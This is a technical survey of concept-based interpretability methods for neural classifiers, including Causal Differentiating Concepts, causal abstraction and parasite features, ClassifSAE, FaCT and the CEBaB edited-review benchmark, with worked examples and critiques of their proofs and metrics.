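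In their main example, a language model reads a short biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters. For occupations in between, such as accountants, it answers yes more often for men than for women. This gives four behaviors: two distinguished by occupation (high-income and low-income), and two distinguished by gender (men and women in the occupations in between).

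A concept is a causal differentiating concept for behaviors $k$ and $l$ if swapping its value between an input from $k$ and one from $l$ turns $k$ into $l$ for at least some inputs, and swapping any other single concept never does. The method assumes that every concept meets this definition for some pair of behaviors. It also assumes that the probability of behavior $k$ is proportional to $\exp(w_k \cdot v)$, where $v$ is the vector of true concept values.

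A small network $\tau$, called the bottleneck, turns the hidden state $z$ into $d$ concept scores. Training minimizes two losses:

$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{pred}} &= -\sum_x \log \hat p\big(k_x \mid \tau(z_x)\big) \\
L_{\text{con}} &= \min_{x \in k,\; x' \in l} \big\lVert \tau(z_{x'}) - \tau(z_x) - \delta_{kl} \big\rVert^2
\end{aligned}$$

$L_{\text{pred}}$ requires the scores to predict each input's behavior $k_x$. $L_{\text{con}}$ is the contrastive loss. For each pair of behaviors, the method chooses a candidate change $\delta_{kl}$ that affects only one score and searches for two inputs that differ by exactly this change. Across all pairs, the candidate changes must cover every score. Otherwise, one score could account for every difference.

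### What the proof establishes

Concepts are identifiable if every solution that fits the data equally well gives the same concepts, apart from harmless differences such as their order. Reconstruction doesn't guarantee this, because rotated concept directions can reconstruct the same hidden states. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues claim that their two losses identify the true concepts up to order and scale.

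The first part of the proof uses only the prediction loss. If the predicted probabilities are exactly right, the learned scores $s$ and the true values $v$ must give the same log-odds between any two behaviors. With $q_k$ for the predictor's learned weights,

$$(q_k - q_0) \cdot s = (w_k - w_0) \cdot v \quad \text{for every behavior } k.$$

If $d$ of these equations are independent, they determine the scores, so $s = Av$ for some fixed matrix $A$. This requires at least $d + 1$ behaviors. A classifier that only rates reviews positive or negative has two behaviors, so the proof covers only one concept and can't be used to separate acting from directing.

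The same equations show that the scores are just combinations of the log-odds between behaviors, so they would fail the earlier check for label tracking, which tests whether the outputs alone predict a score. The method can still be useful for splitting the output into parts that people can name, but it can't find concepts that leave the behavior class unchanged.

The contrastive loss is supposed to make each score depend on one concept. If two inputs differ only in concept $r$, their scores differ by a multiple of column $r$ of $A$. If $L_{\text{con}}$ matches exactly these inputs, that column can have only one nonzero entry. If this holds for every concept, only the order and scale of the scores remain undetermined.

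However, the loss doesn't have to match these inputs, which appears to leave a gap in the proof. Suppose two concepts vary continuously and independently, and the most likely of four behaviors depends on which of $v_1$, $-v_1$, $v_2$ and $-v_2$ is largest. Both assumptions hold. Rotating the scores by 30 degrees makes each score a mix of the two concepts, but the predictor can rotate its weights to match, so $L_{\text{pred}}$ doesn't change. The contrastive loss can still use pairs that differ in only one rotated score, such as (−1, −0.5) and (0.73, 0.5) for the first score and (0.5, −1) and (−0.5, 0.73) for the second. The mixed scores therefore satisfy both losses. The proof rules them out by choosing an input with particular concept values, but in this example no such input has the required behavior.

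The experiments use a stricter loss that may avoid the problem, though the proof doesn't cover it. For each input, the method searches for a match among only five random inputs with the other behavior. This should push the typical difference between two behaviors onto one score, and the mixed scores would do worse.

### Tests with known concepts

Goyal, Daumé and colleagues first generated 20,000 artificial inputs from two or three known concepts, using both linear and nonlinear formulas. They measured disentanglement, which is 1 if each score captures at most one true concept. Their method reached 0.89 to 1.00 in all six settings. An autoencoder reached at most 0.51, or 0.54 with an added prediction loss. The baselines' scores contained nearly all the information about the concepts but mixed the concepts together.

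The next test used real biographies, with behaviors simulated from the gender and occupation labels. Here are the disentanglement scores:

| Source of hidden states | Autoencoder | Autoencoder with prediction loss | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

They also compared their method with ready-made SAEs for Llama. The two SAE features that best predicted the behavior reached at most 0.49 with the smaller SAEs. Choosing the best feature for each true concept raised this to 0.76, still below 0.86. The comparison favors their method because the SAEs were trained to reconstruct hidden states, not to predict these behaviors. They also chose the bottleneck's size by its disentanglement score on validation data, which requires true concept labels that someone looking for unknown concepts wouldn't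 have.

The last experiment looked at when Llama refuses a request. It used 500 harmful prompts, 500 harmless ones and 500 that only look harmful, and sorted the responses into three behaviors by the probability of refusal. With both losses, the three groups of prompts formed clusters that lined up with the two scores. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues interpret one score as harmfulness and the other as topic, and they found a similar pattern in Qwen. However, their evidence is a plot, and they didn't test whether changing either score in the model changes its refusals.

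The choice of behaviors also limits what the method can find. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different refusal directions mainly affect how a model refuses and have little effect on the trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless requests. Sorting responses only by the probability of refusal would miss most of these differences.

### What each method needs

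Several other methods aim for identifiable concepts. *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (Rajendran et al., 2024) proves that concepts can be recovered from sufficiently diverse data. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (*Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts*) learn from data in which several unknown concepts change at once, and report that their method separates even strongly correlated concepts. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) uses relations between concepts over time and at the same moment. All these guarantees depend on assumptions about the data, which are hard to check in a real language model.

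| Method | Information needed besides the network and its inputs | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization and SAEs | None | Good reconstruction, but no general guarantee of separate concepts |
| Causal Differentiating Concepts | Behavior classes, which can come from the model's outputs | Separate, unnamed concepts if the assumptions hold and the gap in the proof can be closed |
| Multi-concept shifts | Data in which several unknown concepts change | Unnamed concepts related to the true ones by simple transformations, under assumptions |
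| CausaLM | A chosen concept and a causal graph | An estimate of the effect of removing the concept |
| Causal Proxy Models | Concept labels and counterfactual texts, or existing texts that approximate them | Predicted effects of named changes, with an error that can be measured on edited texts |

Sorting outputs takes much less work than rewriting thousands of texts. But people who rewrite a review know what they changed, while with an unsupervised method they have to guess what each score means. A practical compromise is to find concepts without labels and then edit a few inputs to test the proposed names.

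### Maps that can fit anything

Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Researchers train an alignment map, an invertible function that turns the hidden state into new coordinates, and assign some of those coordinates to a variable in the algorithm. They then swap the assigned coordinates between two inputs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of outputs that match the algorithm's prediction.

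Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with unrestricted maps, almost any network can pass this test for almost any algorithm. They assume, among other things, that each input has its own hidden state, that every possible output comes from some hidden state, and that the network solves the task. An unrestricted map can then effectively work out the input from the hidden state, compute the algorithm's output itself, and choose a hidden state that makes the network produce that output.

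They showed that such maps can also be learned in practice. On sentences like those about Mary and John, nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model. A high score from a flexible map is therefore weak evidence about the network. However, the proof doesn't guarantee that a map can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs, and in another task the maps stayed near 50% for one of three algorithms.

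Restricting the map to linear functions helps but doesn't solve the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe linear maps that join two unrelated directions. Suppose a hidden state has one entry for the subject's gender, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and one for grammatical number, −0.5 for both words. The head ignores gender and chooses a plural verb if the number entry is positive. Now use the sum and the difference of the two entries as new coordinates:

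| | Gender | Number | Sum | Number minus gender | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Man" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | Singular |
| "Woman" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | Singular |
| "Man" with the sum from "woman" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Plural |

The swap makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb's number, although the head never uses gender. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such a map in a real Pythia model. They found another in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed to control whether the model carries a one in two-digit addition. Removing the two directions involved lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them. Other parts of the model could have compensated, but the result shows why researchers should pair swap tests with ablation.

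This objection also applies to Causal Differentiating Concepts. Its bottleneck can have up to 16 layers, which may be enough to compute concepts that the language model never uses. The biography experiment shows that this is possible. The simulated behaviors came from the gender and occupation labels, not from the language models' answers, yet the method recovered both concepts from the models' hidden states. The high scores show that the hidden states contain information about gender and occupation, but not that the models use either one to judge income. Testing that would require changing the gender or occupation in a biography and comparing the model's own answers.

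## Balancing reconstruction, impact and interpretability

Most of these training objectives combine several goals, so someone has to decide how much each one counts. The two-feature example shows how much can depend on that decision. There, $z_1$ has variance 9, $z_2$ has variance 1, the logit is $4z_2$, and there is room for only one concept. Suppose the loss is the mean squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the mean squared error in the logit. Keeping $z_1$ then costs $1 + 16\lambda$, while keeping $z_2$ costs 9 for every $\lambda$. The costs are equal when

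$$1 + 16\lambda = 9, \qquad \lambda = 0.5 .$$

| $\lambda$ | Cost of keeping $z_1$ | Cost of keeping $z_2$ | Better concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | $z_1$ |
| 0.4 | 7.4 | 9 | $z_1$ |
| 0.6 | 10.6 | 9 | $z_2$ |
| 10 | 161 | 9 | $z_2$ |

The explanation stays the same as $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 0.4, then changes completely between 0.4 and 0.6. No mixture of the two features has a lower loss than the better single feature. Adding the output term is equivalent to rescaling $z_2$ to a variance of $1 + 16\lambda$ and then running PCA, which keeps the feature with the larger variance.

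The value 0.5 also depends on the units. If the logit were $40z_2$, the switch would come at $\lambda = 0.005$. Multiplying the hidden states by 10 and dividing the head's weight by 10 would leave every prediction the same but move the switch to $\lambda = 50$. A weight that works for one network, such as the $10^{-5}$ that Bhusal and colleagues recommend for FACE on ImageNet, is therefore little help in choosing the weight for another.

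Karvonen avoids the problem of units by rescaling the output term at every batch until it equals the reconstruction error. But under this rule, training would keep whichever concept it started with. In the example, a concept at $z_1$ has a reconstruction error of 1 and a logit error of 16, so the rule sets $\lambda$ to 1/16, which leaves $z_1$ the better choice. At $z_2$ the logit error is zero, so the rule makes $\lambda$ enormous, which favors $z_2$. The rule is fine for a short final adjustment of a trained SAE, which is how Karvonen uses it, but a search for new concepts still needs a range of weights.

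### ClassifSAE

Le Bail and colleagues designed ClassifSAE to find concepts that are influential and easy to interpret. It starts with a TopK SAE that has twice as many features as the hidden state has dimensions and activates at most ten per sentence. It then adds two terms to the loss.

The first addition is a small linear classifier $r$, which trains together with the SAE. It sees only a reserved group of 20 features, with scores $s_{\text{class}}$, and has to reproduce the class $\hat y$ that the language model predicted:

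$$L_{\text{class}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(r(s_{\text{class}}),\, \hat y\big).$$

This pushes information about the prediction into the reserved features, while the other features help rebuild the hidden state. After training, Le Bail and colleagues keep the reserved features as the concepts and set the others to zero.

The other addition is a penalty on features that fire too often. For each feature $j$, let $B_j$ be the 10% of inputs in the batch with the highest scores. The penalty adds up the scores on the remaining inputs:

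$$L_{\text{sparse}} = \sum_j \sum_{x \notin B_j} |s_j(x)| .$$

A batch has 500 sentences. A feature with a score of 1 on 40 of them costs nothing, while one with a score of 1 on 200 of them costs 150. The total loss is

$$L = 0.01\, L_{\text{SAE}} + L_{\text{class}} + 0.01\, L_{\text{sparse}},$$

where $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the usual SAE loss, based on reconstruction error.

Training never runs the language model's own head, so $L_{\text{class}}$ rewards concept scores from which a linear map can predict the class. This is a form of completeness, and the loss doesn't directly reward recovery or impact. One feature per class, each a copy of the predicted label, would satisfy the loss perfectly.

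The penalty discourages this solution. On AG-News, a copy of one class would fire on about 25% of articles, well above the 10% limit, so at least three features would have to share each class. They could still divide it arbitrarily, but the examples that Le Bail and colleagues show are recognisable subtopics, such as technology companies and cybersecurity. A drawback of the limit is that a real reason present in 30% of sentences also has to be split up or weakened.

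### Five methods on seven language models

Le Bail and colleagues compared ClassifSAE with independent component analysis (ICA), ConceptSHAP, HI-Concept and a standard TopK SAE. They explained seven language models on AG-News, IMDB and two sets of tweets, one labelled for offensive language and the other for sentiment. They set each method to find 20 concepts. The table gives averages over the four datasets for the smallest model, BERT, and the largest, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The flip rate is conditional, and coherence measures the similarity in meaning between sentences in which a concept is active.

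| Method | Model | Recovery accuracy | Flip rate | Coherence | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | BERT | 99.52% | 2.48% | 0.01 | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | BERT | 96.50% | 6.63% | 0.25 | 38% |
| HI-Concept | BERT | 99.33% | 29.66% | 0.18 | 39% |
| TopK SAE | BERT | 97.39% | 2.04% | 0.31 | 20% |
| ClassifSAE | BERT | 97.75% | 9.86% | 0.45 | 10% |
| ICA | Llama | 93.57% | 3.74% | 0.04 | 100% |
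| ConceptSHAP | Llama | 89.16% | 2.38% | 0.39 | 25% |
| HI-Concept | Llama | 98.26% | 7.30% | 0.10 | 61% |
| TopK SAE | Llama | 88.90% | 16.03% | 0.07 | 42% |
| ClassifSAE | Llama | 96.35% | 17.56% | 0.37 | 10% |

On BERT, HI-Concept flips three times as many labels as ClassifSAE, but its concepts are much less coherent. On Llama, ClassifSAE beats HI-Concept on both measures, though ConceptSHAP's concepts are slightly more coherent than ClassifSAE's. HI-Concept has the highest flip rate on the other six models, and ClassifSAE has the highest coherence on every model except Llama.

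The reversal on Llama depends on using conditional rates. Multiplying each flip rate by the activation rate gives a rough global rate of about 4.5% for HI-Concept and 1.8% for ClassifSAE on Llama, so HI-Concept's concepts still account for more of the classifier's overall behaviour. On BERT, the global rates are about 12% and 1%.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. HI-Concept has the higher conditional flip rate in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, and ClassifSAE in the other 14. HI-Concept's better average comes from a few very large leads, mostly on AG-News and IMDB. On offensive tweets, the order of the two methods reverses even for BERT, with 1.7% for HI-Concept and 10.3% for ClassifSAE.

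Some of those leads look too large. For DeBERTa on AG-News, HI-Concept's flip rate was 81%, and the average concept was active in 26% of articles. With 20 concepts, about five are active per article, and removing any one of them would usually change the predicted news section. A typical article is unlikely to have five concepts that are each indispensable to the prediction. A decoder with large weights that cancel out would produce the same pattern. Editing the original hidden state without the decoder would help to show whether the effect comes from the concepts or the decoder.

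ClassifSAE also trains much faster, because it needs only stored hidden states and predicted labels, while ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept have to run the layers after the split at every training step. On AG-News with Llama, training took 14 minutes for ClassifSAE, 46 for ConceptSHAP and 84 for HI-Concept. For BERT it took about 3, 9 and 11 minutes. Le Bail and colleagues used only one random seed, although ClassifSAE could be trained with several in the time one HI-Concept run takes on Llama.

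### Sentence similarity as a stand-in for interpretability

To measure coherence without human judges, Le Bail and colleagues compute a score that they call ConceptSim:

1. Split a concept's scores on the test sentences into a low and a high group, and count the sentences in the high group as active.
2. Turn each active sentence into a vector with Sentence-BERT, a model that gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings.
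3. Average the cosine similarity over all pairs of active sentences.
4. Average over concepts, with more weight on concepts that have more pairs, so that a rare concept found in a few near-identical sentences can't dominate.
5. Standardise the result using the mean and variance of the similarities between all sentences in the dataset.

A coherence of 0.45 means that two sentences with the same concept are, on average, 0.45 standard deviations more similar than two random sentences. The score is reproducible and takes little compute, but it doesn't measure whether a person can name what the sentences have in common.

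It also favours rare concepts. A concept active in every sentence scores 0, because its pairs are all the pairs in the dataset. Some of ClassifSAE's lead may therefore come directly from the penalty on frequent features. A fairer comparison would match concepts by activation rate.

Concepts that copy the class label can also score well on coherence, at least on news. Two sports articles resemble each other more than a sports article resembles a business article, so a concept that activates whenever the model predicts "Sports" would look coherent.

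The score hardly distinguishes between methods on IMDB film reviews, where it was between 0.29 and 0.31 before standardisation for every method and model. These reviews average 234 words, so sharing one complaint probably has little effect on the similarity of two whole reviews. Le Bail and colleagues write that ClassifSAE was more coherent for every model and task, but on IMDB, HI-Concept scored slightly higher on three of the seven models.

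### Reconstruction against output matching

Rebuilding hidden states competes with matching predictions only when the concepts can't do both, as in the two-feature example when only one concept is allowed. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) finds that enlarging an SAE's dictionary while holding the number of active features fixed lowers both reconstruction error and the KL divergence between predictions, and that a power law relates the two. Allowing more active features also helps. Karvonen found that end-to-end training had no advantage over training on reconstruction alone when 160 features could be active per token, although the short final adjustment still helped a little. FACE's insertion and deletion scores rose sharply between 5 and 25 concepts per class and then levelled off.

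Reconstruction is worse when concepts are few or the objective has no reconstruction term. FACE reconstructed less accurately than ICE, and end-to-end SAEs without a reconstruction term reconstructed hidden states poorly.

Adding capacity can make the list of concepts longer and harder to read, and a larger dictionary may fit human concepts less well. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched groups of SAE features to concepts that people had annotated in images. In SAEs for the image models CLIP and DINOv2, scores on their perturbation-based measure of this match could get worse as the dictionary grew.

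Output matching can increase or decrease the usefulness of the features. After Karvonen's short adjustment, SAEs that use a sparsity penalty instead of the TopK rule got better at changing one fact about a city, such as its location, without changing the language spoken there, but worse at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier.

### Recovery against impact

Reconstruction and impact can conflict. On BERT, for example, ICA recovered 99.5% of predictions, but removing one of its concepts flipped only 2.5% of labels.

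Reconstruction and impact don't always conflict. HI-Concept had both a higher recovery accuracy and a higher flip rate than ConceptSHAP on all seven models. It adds both a reconstruction loss and an impact term, so this comparison alone can't isolate the impact term's effect on recovery. Zhao and colleagues found that the term reduced recovery very little on AG-News. The clearest sign of a loss is their result for BERT on film reviews, where they tripled the term's weight.

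Poor recovery can also inflate impact. For Llama on the sentiment tweets, the standard SAE flipped more than 28% of labels, the highest rate of the five methods, but recovered only 70.5% of predictions, below the 80% minimum that Le Bail and colleagues set when they tuned the methods. A badly rebuilt hidden state may lie close to the boundary between two classes, where removing almost anything changes the label.

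Good results on both measures aren't enough either, since label copies and decoders with large, cancelling weights can achieve them. Requiring a minimum recovery accuracy therefore doesn't sufficiently constrain the impact term by itself.

### Impact against coherence

Le Bail and colleagues conclude that current methods don't fully reconcile causal influence with interpretability. Their averages support this, but the individual results are more mixed. Only 11 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset show the expected trade-off, where HI-Concept produces more flips and ClassifSAE has higher coherence. ClassifSAE is better on both measures in 14 combinations. HI-Concept is better on both in the remaining three, all on IMDB, though barely on coherence.

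HI-Concept's lower average coherence compared with ConceptSHAP could be due to its impact term or to its lower activation threshold. HI-Concept counted a concept as active when its score was above 0.05, while ConceptSHAP used a threshold between 0.1 and 0.3. A lower threshold makes concepts active in more sentences, which tends to lower coherence. Varying the impact weight with the threshold fixed would be a better test of the impact term's effect.

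Le Bail and colleagues tested ClassifSAE's additions separately, using Pythia-1B on AG-News. The joint classifier greatly increased the concepts' impact, and the frequency penalty mainly increased their coherence. An SAE with neither was the worst on both measures, so impact and coherence can improve together up to a point. But coherence was highest with the penalty alone, so adding the classifier increased impact and lost some coherence. This is the study's best evidence of a real trade-off, though it covers only one model and one dataset.

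They also removed several concepts of the same class together. Accuracy fell steadily with ClassifSAE, but with the standard SAE it fell little at first and matched ClassifSAE's drop only once all the concepts for the class were gone. The standard SAE's concepts were evidently redundant, so their low impact when ablated one at a time understates how much the head depends on them as a group.

Steering experiments provide less direct evidence, because they add a feature to a hidden state instead of removing it. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe each feature and predict which texts activate it. To measure steering, they had another model judge whether the steered text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and remained fluent.

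The rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.30. In about 65% of pairs of SAEs, the more interpretable one also steered better, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among the SAEs with the fewest active features and close to zero or slightly negative among those with the most.

Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that most changed how concentrated the next-word predictions were. This improved steering, but the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. They seem to have correlated interpretability with the improvement from this selection, and an SAE that already steered well had less room to improve. Even so, the result gives no reason to expect the most influential features to be the easiest to interpret.

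*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) suggests why. It gives each feature two scores. The input score measures how well the words most associated with the feature's direction match the text that activates it. The output score measures how well those same words match the feature's effect on generated text. Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. Most ways of naming a feature rely on the text that activates it, so they can favour features that describe the input well but have little effect on the output.

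### Building the concepts into the network

Another option is to make the network's predictions pass through the concepts. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) does this for image classifiers by inserting a TopK SAE at one or more layers of a trained B-cos network, whose weights stay fixed. The layers after each SAE receive only its reconstruction of the hidden state. The network with the SAEs inserted is itself the classifier, so reconstruction error can lower its accuracy but can't make the explanation describe a different network.

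A unit in a B-cos layer has a weight vector $\hat w$ of length 1 and no constant term. For an input $x$, it computes

$$|\cos(\hat w, x)|^{B-1}\,(\hat w \cdot x).$$

The output is larger when the input points in the same direction as the weights. Once we know $x$, the cosine is just a number, so the output is a weighted sum of the entries of $x$. A stack of such layers can likewise be written as a single matrix that depends on the input. If $\tilde w_c(\hat z)$ is the row of this matrix for class $c$, and concept $k$ has score $s_k$ and direction $u_k$, then

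$$\text{logit}_c = \sum_k s_k\, \big(\tilde w_c(\hat z) \cdot u_k\big).$$

Each term is one concept's contribution, summed over image locations, and these contributions add up exactly to the logit. The SAE has no constant terms either, because they would add something that belongs to no concept. The same calculation traces a concept's score back to the pixels.

A concept's contribution can differ from the effect of removing that concept, even when the contributions sum exactly to the output. For example, if a single unit has $B = 2$ and $\hat w = (0.6, 0.8)$, and two concepts have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and scores 3 and 4, the rebuilt hidden state is (3, 4) and the output is 5.

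| Concept | Contribution | Output without it | Drop in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), score 3 | 1.8 | 2.56 | 2.44 |
| (0, 1), score 4 | 3.2 | 1.08 | 3.92 |
| Sum | 5.0 | | 6.36 |

Removing a concept also changes the cosine, and with it the weights of the remaining concept. The contributions exactly account for one prediction, but ablation is still necessary to learn what would happen without a concept.

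Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested the contributions by deleting concepts in order from the largest contribution to the smallest. Accuracy fell faster than when they ranked concepts by Sobol indices or gradients. Because there were thousands of concepts, they computed the Sobol indices with far fewer samples than CRAFT uses, which may have weakened that comparison. At early layers, much of the drop in accuracy came from a few concepts that were active in every image. FaCT's ranking was still the best when they did not delete these concepts.

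To measure whether a concept picks out the same thing in different images, they use features from DINOv2. For concept $k$ and image $I$, let $e_k(I)$ be the average DINOv2 feature over the pixels, weighted by how much each pixel contributes to the concept. With $a_k(I)$ for the concept's strength in the image, scaled to sum to 1 over all images,

$$\text{consistency}_k = \sum_{I \neq J} a_k(I)\, a_k(J)\, \cos\big(e_k(I), e_k(J)\big).$$

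The C²-score is the average consistency of the concepts minus the consistency of a concept that marks random pixels. At the third of four blocks in a DenseNet, the score was 0.11 for the network's own channels and 0.39 for FaCT's concepts. Across all the networks and layers tested, FaCT lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3% relative to the original B-cos networks. This comparison leaves out any accuracy lost by using B-cos layers.

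Like ConceptSim, the C²-score can be high for concepts that just copy the class label. Random pixels had a consistency of 0.0005 across all of ImageNet but 0.40 on average within a single class. If all classes share one set of concepts, a concept that fired on only one class and marked random pixels would therefore score about 0.40, as much as FaCT's average.

A separate measurement makes this explanation unlikely for FaCT as a whole. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues computed how widely each concept's activation spreads across classes. They found both class-specific concepts, such as a fox's head, and widely shared ones, such as fur. Shared concepts also help to explain mistakes. When the network misclassified a picture of basketball as volleyball, concepts for balls and jerseys contributed to both logits.

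FaCT has no impact weight to set, but the number of active concepts plays a similar role. More active concepts give higher accuracy and longer explanations, and earlier layers need more of them. The method is an option for someone who can choose the classifier, but if a classifier is already in use, FaCT would explain a replacement for it rather than the original.

### Setting the weights

If the network cannot be changed, the weights on the loss terms need tuning, and each term makes some measures less informative than others.

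| Term in the loss | Measures that it improves directly | More independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Reconstruction error | Recovery accuracy, ablation effects |
| Output matching | KL divergence, recovery accuracy | The same removal in the original and rebuilt hidden states |
| Impact | Probability change, flip rate | Removal without the decoder, variation within each predicted class |
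| Joint classifier | Accuracy of that classifier | Flip rate with the network's own head |
| Frequency penalty | Activation rate | Coherence at equal activation rates |

A reasonable procedure is:

1. Fix the layer, the number of concepts, the activation threshold and the replacement value for ablation. Divide each loss by a natural scale, such as the variance of the hidden states for reconstruction error, so that the weights don't depend on arbitrary units.
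2. Split the data into training, validation and test sets. Set a minimum recovery accuracy before looking at any results.
3. Train with a weight of zero and with weights spread over several powers of ten. Where the concepts change suddenly, as they do at 0.5 in the two-feature example, try more values in between.
4. Repeat every setting with several seeds, and ignore differences smaller than the spread between seeds. In Bhusal and colleagues' five runs on CelebA with ResNet-34, CRAFT's KL divergence averaged 0.110 with a standard deviation of 0.066, so a single run could have been badly misleading.
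5. Plot every measure against the weight on the validation data: reconstruction error, recovery accuracy, KL divergence, global and conditional effects, activation rate, coherence, and the share of each score's variance that lies between predicted classes. Show each dataset separately.
6. Drop any setting that another one matches or beats on every measure. Then reject those that win only on the measure they were trained for. If a higher impact weight doubles the flip rate but removal without the decoder has no more effect than before, the extra flips probably come from the decoder.
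7. Choose among the remaining settings according to the purpose of the explanation, and run the test set once. Someone looking for rare but decisive errors should give more weight to conditional effects, while someone describing the classifier's usual behaviour should give more to global ones.

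## Checking explanations against known effects and human predictions

Ablation relies on a direction, a score and often a decoder, all of which the explanation itself supplies. Two other checks need none of these. One changes the input and records how the network responds. The other tests whether people who have seen the explanation can predict the network's output.

### Changing the input

The causal concept effect (CaCE) of Goyal and colleagues is the difference in a network's average output between inputs with a concept imposed and inputs without it:

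$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = E_g[f(x) \mid do(C=1)] - E_g[f(x) \mid do(C=0)].$$

The subscript $g$ stands for the process that produces the inputs, and the effect depends on that process. To measure how cars affect a classifier of street scenes, we could paste the same cut-out car onto every photograph, or photograph streets with and without cars. The classifier may respond differently in the two cases. The definition also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same. This assumption fails if concepts exclude one another.

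Goyal and colleagues tested this on images they composed themselves, so they knew the true effect. One dataset contained the coloured bars. In another, they pasted an object onto photographs of bathrooms and showers, always at the same size and in the same place. They chose these classes for being easy to confuse. With more distinct classes, the network ignored the object.

| Images | Share with the concept in each class | True effect | Generative model | Difference in averages | TCAV |
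|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Scenes | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Scenes | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The difference in averages compares existing, unaltered images with and without the concept. In the top row, it is 0.21 because more of the horizontal bars are red, even though the network ignores colour. TCAV scores are shares of images, not effect sizes, but 0.76 is still misleading for a concept with no effect.

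For the generative model column, Goyal and colleagues trained a network to produce pairs of images that differ only in the concept. This worked well when the network generated both images. When it had to alter an existing image, the estimates for the second and third rows fell to 0.30 and 0.04. It is therefore safer to test a generative model on cases with a known answer before using it to edit images.

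Two checks against a known effect are almost always available. The first uses the class itself, since turning a picture of one digit into another should change the output a great deal. On coloured digits, Goyal and colleagues measured an average change of 0.152, where the largest possible over ten classes is 0.2. The second uses a dummy concept assigned to images at random, which should have no effect, and they measured 0.003. Passing both tests doesn't prove that other estimates are right, but failing either suggests that they are badly wrong.

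Later papers use the name "causal concept effect" for a different quantity. Zhao and colleagues cite Goyal and colleagues for the effect they report, but compute it by removing a concept from the rebuilt hidden state. They use absolute changes in the main text and signed changes in the appendix.

Ablating a concept can show a smaller or larger effect than changing the input. If a classifier stores "acting" along two directions and either is enough for its prediction, ablating one has no effect, while deleting the complaint about the acting from the review removes both. If a decoder has large weights that cancel out, an ablation can have a large effect that no edit of the review would reproduce.

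### Restaurant reviews edited by people

For text, people can make the changes. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews to change one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise). Each aspect could be positive, negative or not mentioned. Five workers then labelled every text, and the majority label matched the intended change for 99% of the edits. The final dataset has 15,089 texts.

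Two versions of a review that differ only in the label of one aspect form an edit pair. For example, one version praises the lobster and the decor but complains about the waiter, and the other is the same except that it calls the lobster terrible. The classifier rates both, and the difference between its two lists of class probabilities is the reference effect of food for this review. An explanation method has to predict this difference without seeing the edited version.

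Abraham and colleagues average the distance between the predicted and actual differences over all pairs. They use three distances, because each misses something. Suppose there are three classes and the actual change is (0.5, 0.1, −0.6):

| Predicted change | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance | Difference in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.05, −0.3) | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| (−0.5, −0.1, 0.6) | 2 | 1.57 | 0 |

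The upper prediction points in the right direction but is half the correct length, so its cosine distance is zero. The lower one has the correct length, so its difference in length is zero even though it points in exactly the wrong direction.

The simplest baseline finds another real review with the aspect labels the edited version should have, and uses the classifier's prediction for that review. On a BERT classifier, this was the best method overall. INLP, which removes a concept from the hidden state by repeated projection, tied with it on cosine distance. S-Learner, a regression from aspect labels to the classifier's outputs, was the only other method to match the best result on any distance. TCAV, ConceptSHAP, CausaLM and the difference in averages all did worse.

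The comparison is somewhat unfair to TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM. The baseline and S-Learner use predicted labels for all four aspects and are given the specific change whose effect they must predict. The other three methods have no information about whether the food is supposed to get better or worse. Their results show that they predict the effect of a specific change poorly, but they might still rank concepts correctly.

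The reviews also show how explaining a classifier differs from explaining human ratings. Changing a review's description of the food from negative to positive raised the workers' overall ratings by 1.84 stars on average and BERT's by 1.90. The same change for service raised the workers' ratings by 0.98 stars and BERT's by 1.42. A faithful explanation of BERT should therefore give service an effect of 1.42 stars, even though this overstates how much service mattered to the workers.

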